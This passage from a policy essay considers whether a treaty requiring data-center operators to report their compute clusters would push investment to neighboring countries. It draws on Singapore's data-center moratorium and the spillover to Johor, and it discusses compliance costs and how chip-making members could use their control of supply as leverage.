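Governments that compete for investment worry that a reporting law will drive investors to neighboring countries, and Southeast Asia's recent history gives them some reason. Singapore stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022 over concerns about land and energy, and demand spilled over into the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. Johor has 397 of Malaysia's 505 megawatts of existing data-center capacity, according to AMRO. Chinese companies have also reportedly rented chips in Southeast Asia, which suggests that demand for computing can move in response to laws as well as land prices.

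A reporting duty burdens operators much less than a ban on building. If four declarations a year cost Hall A's owner $50,000, that would be 0.01 percent of what it paid for its chips, and cheap power, land and fast connections would matter far more to its choice of country. The operators most likely to leave are those that need to hide their customers or the origin of their chips. A host country might be glad to lose them, but the treaty would not benefit if they reopened in a country with no register.

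Lax rules can also deter investment. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects with no clear way to comply with American rules could have trouble raising money. A host country that could show where its chips were could help reassure lenders, and would have a better case for removal from a list of risky destinations.

A common minimum standard for reporting would remove most of the advantage operators could gain by moving from one state party to another. Members that make advanced chips could refuse large orders from countries outside the treaty unless the buyer's government kept a register of compute clusters and admitted inspectors. That would work only while those members controlled most of the supply, and a poor country would need help setting up its register before the refusals began.
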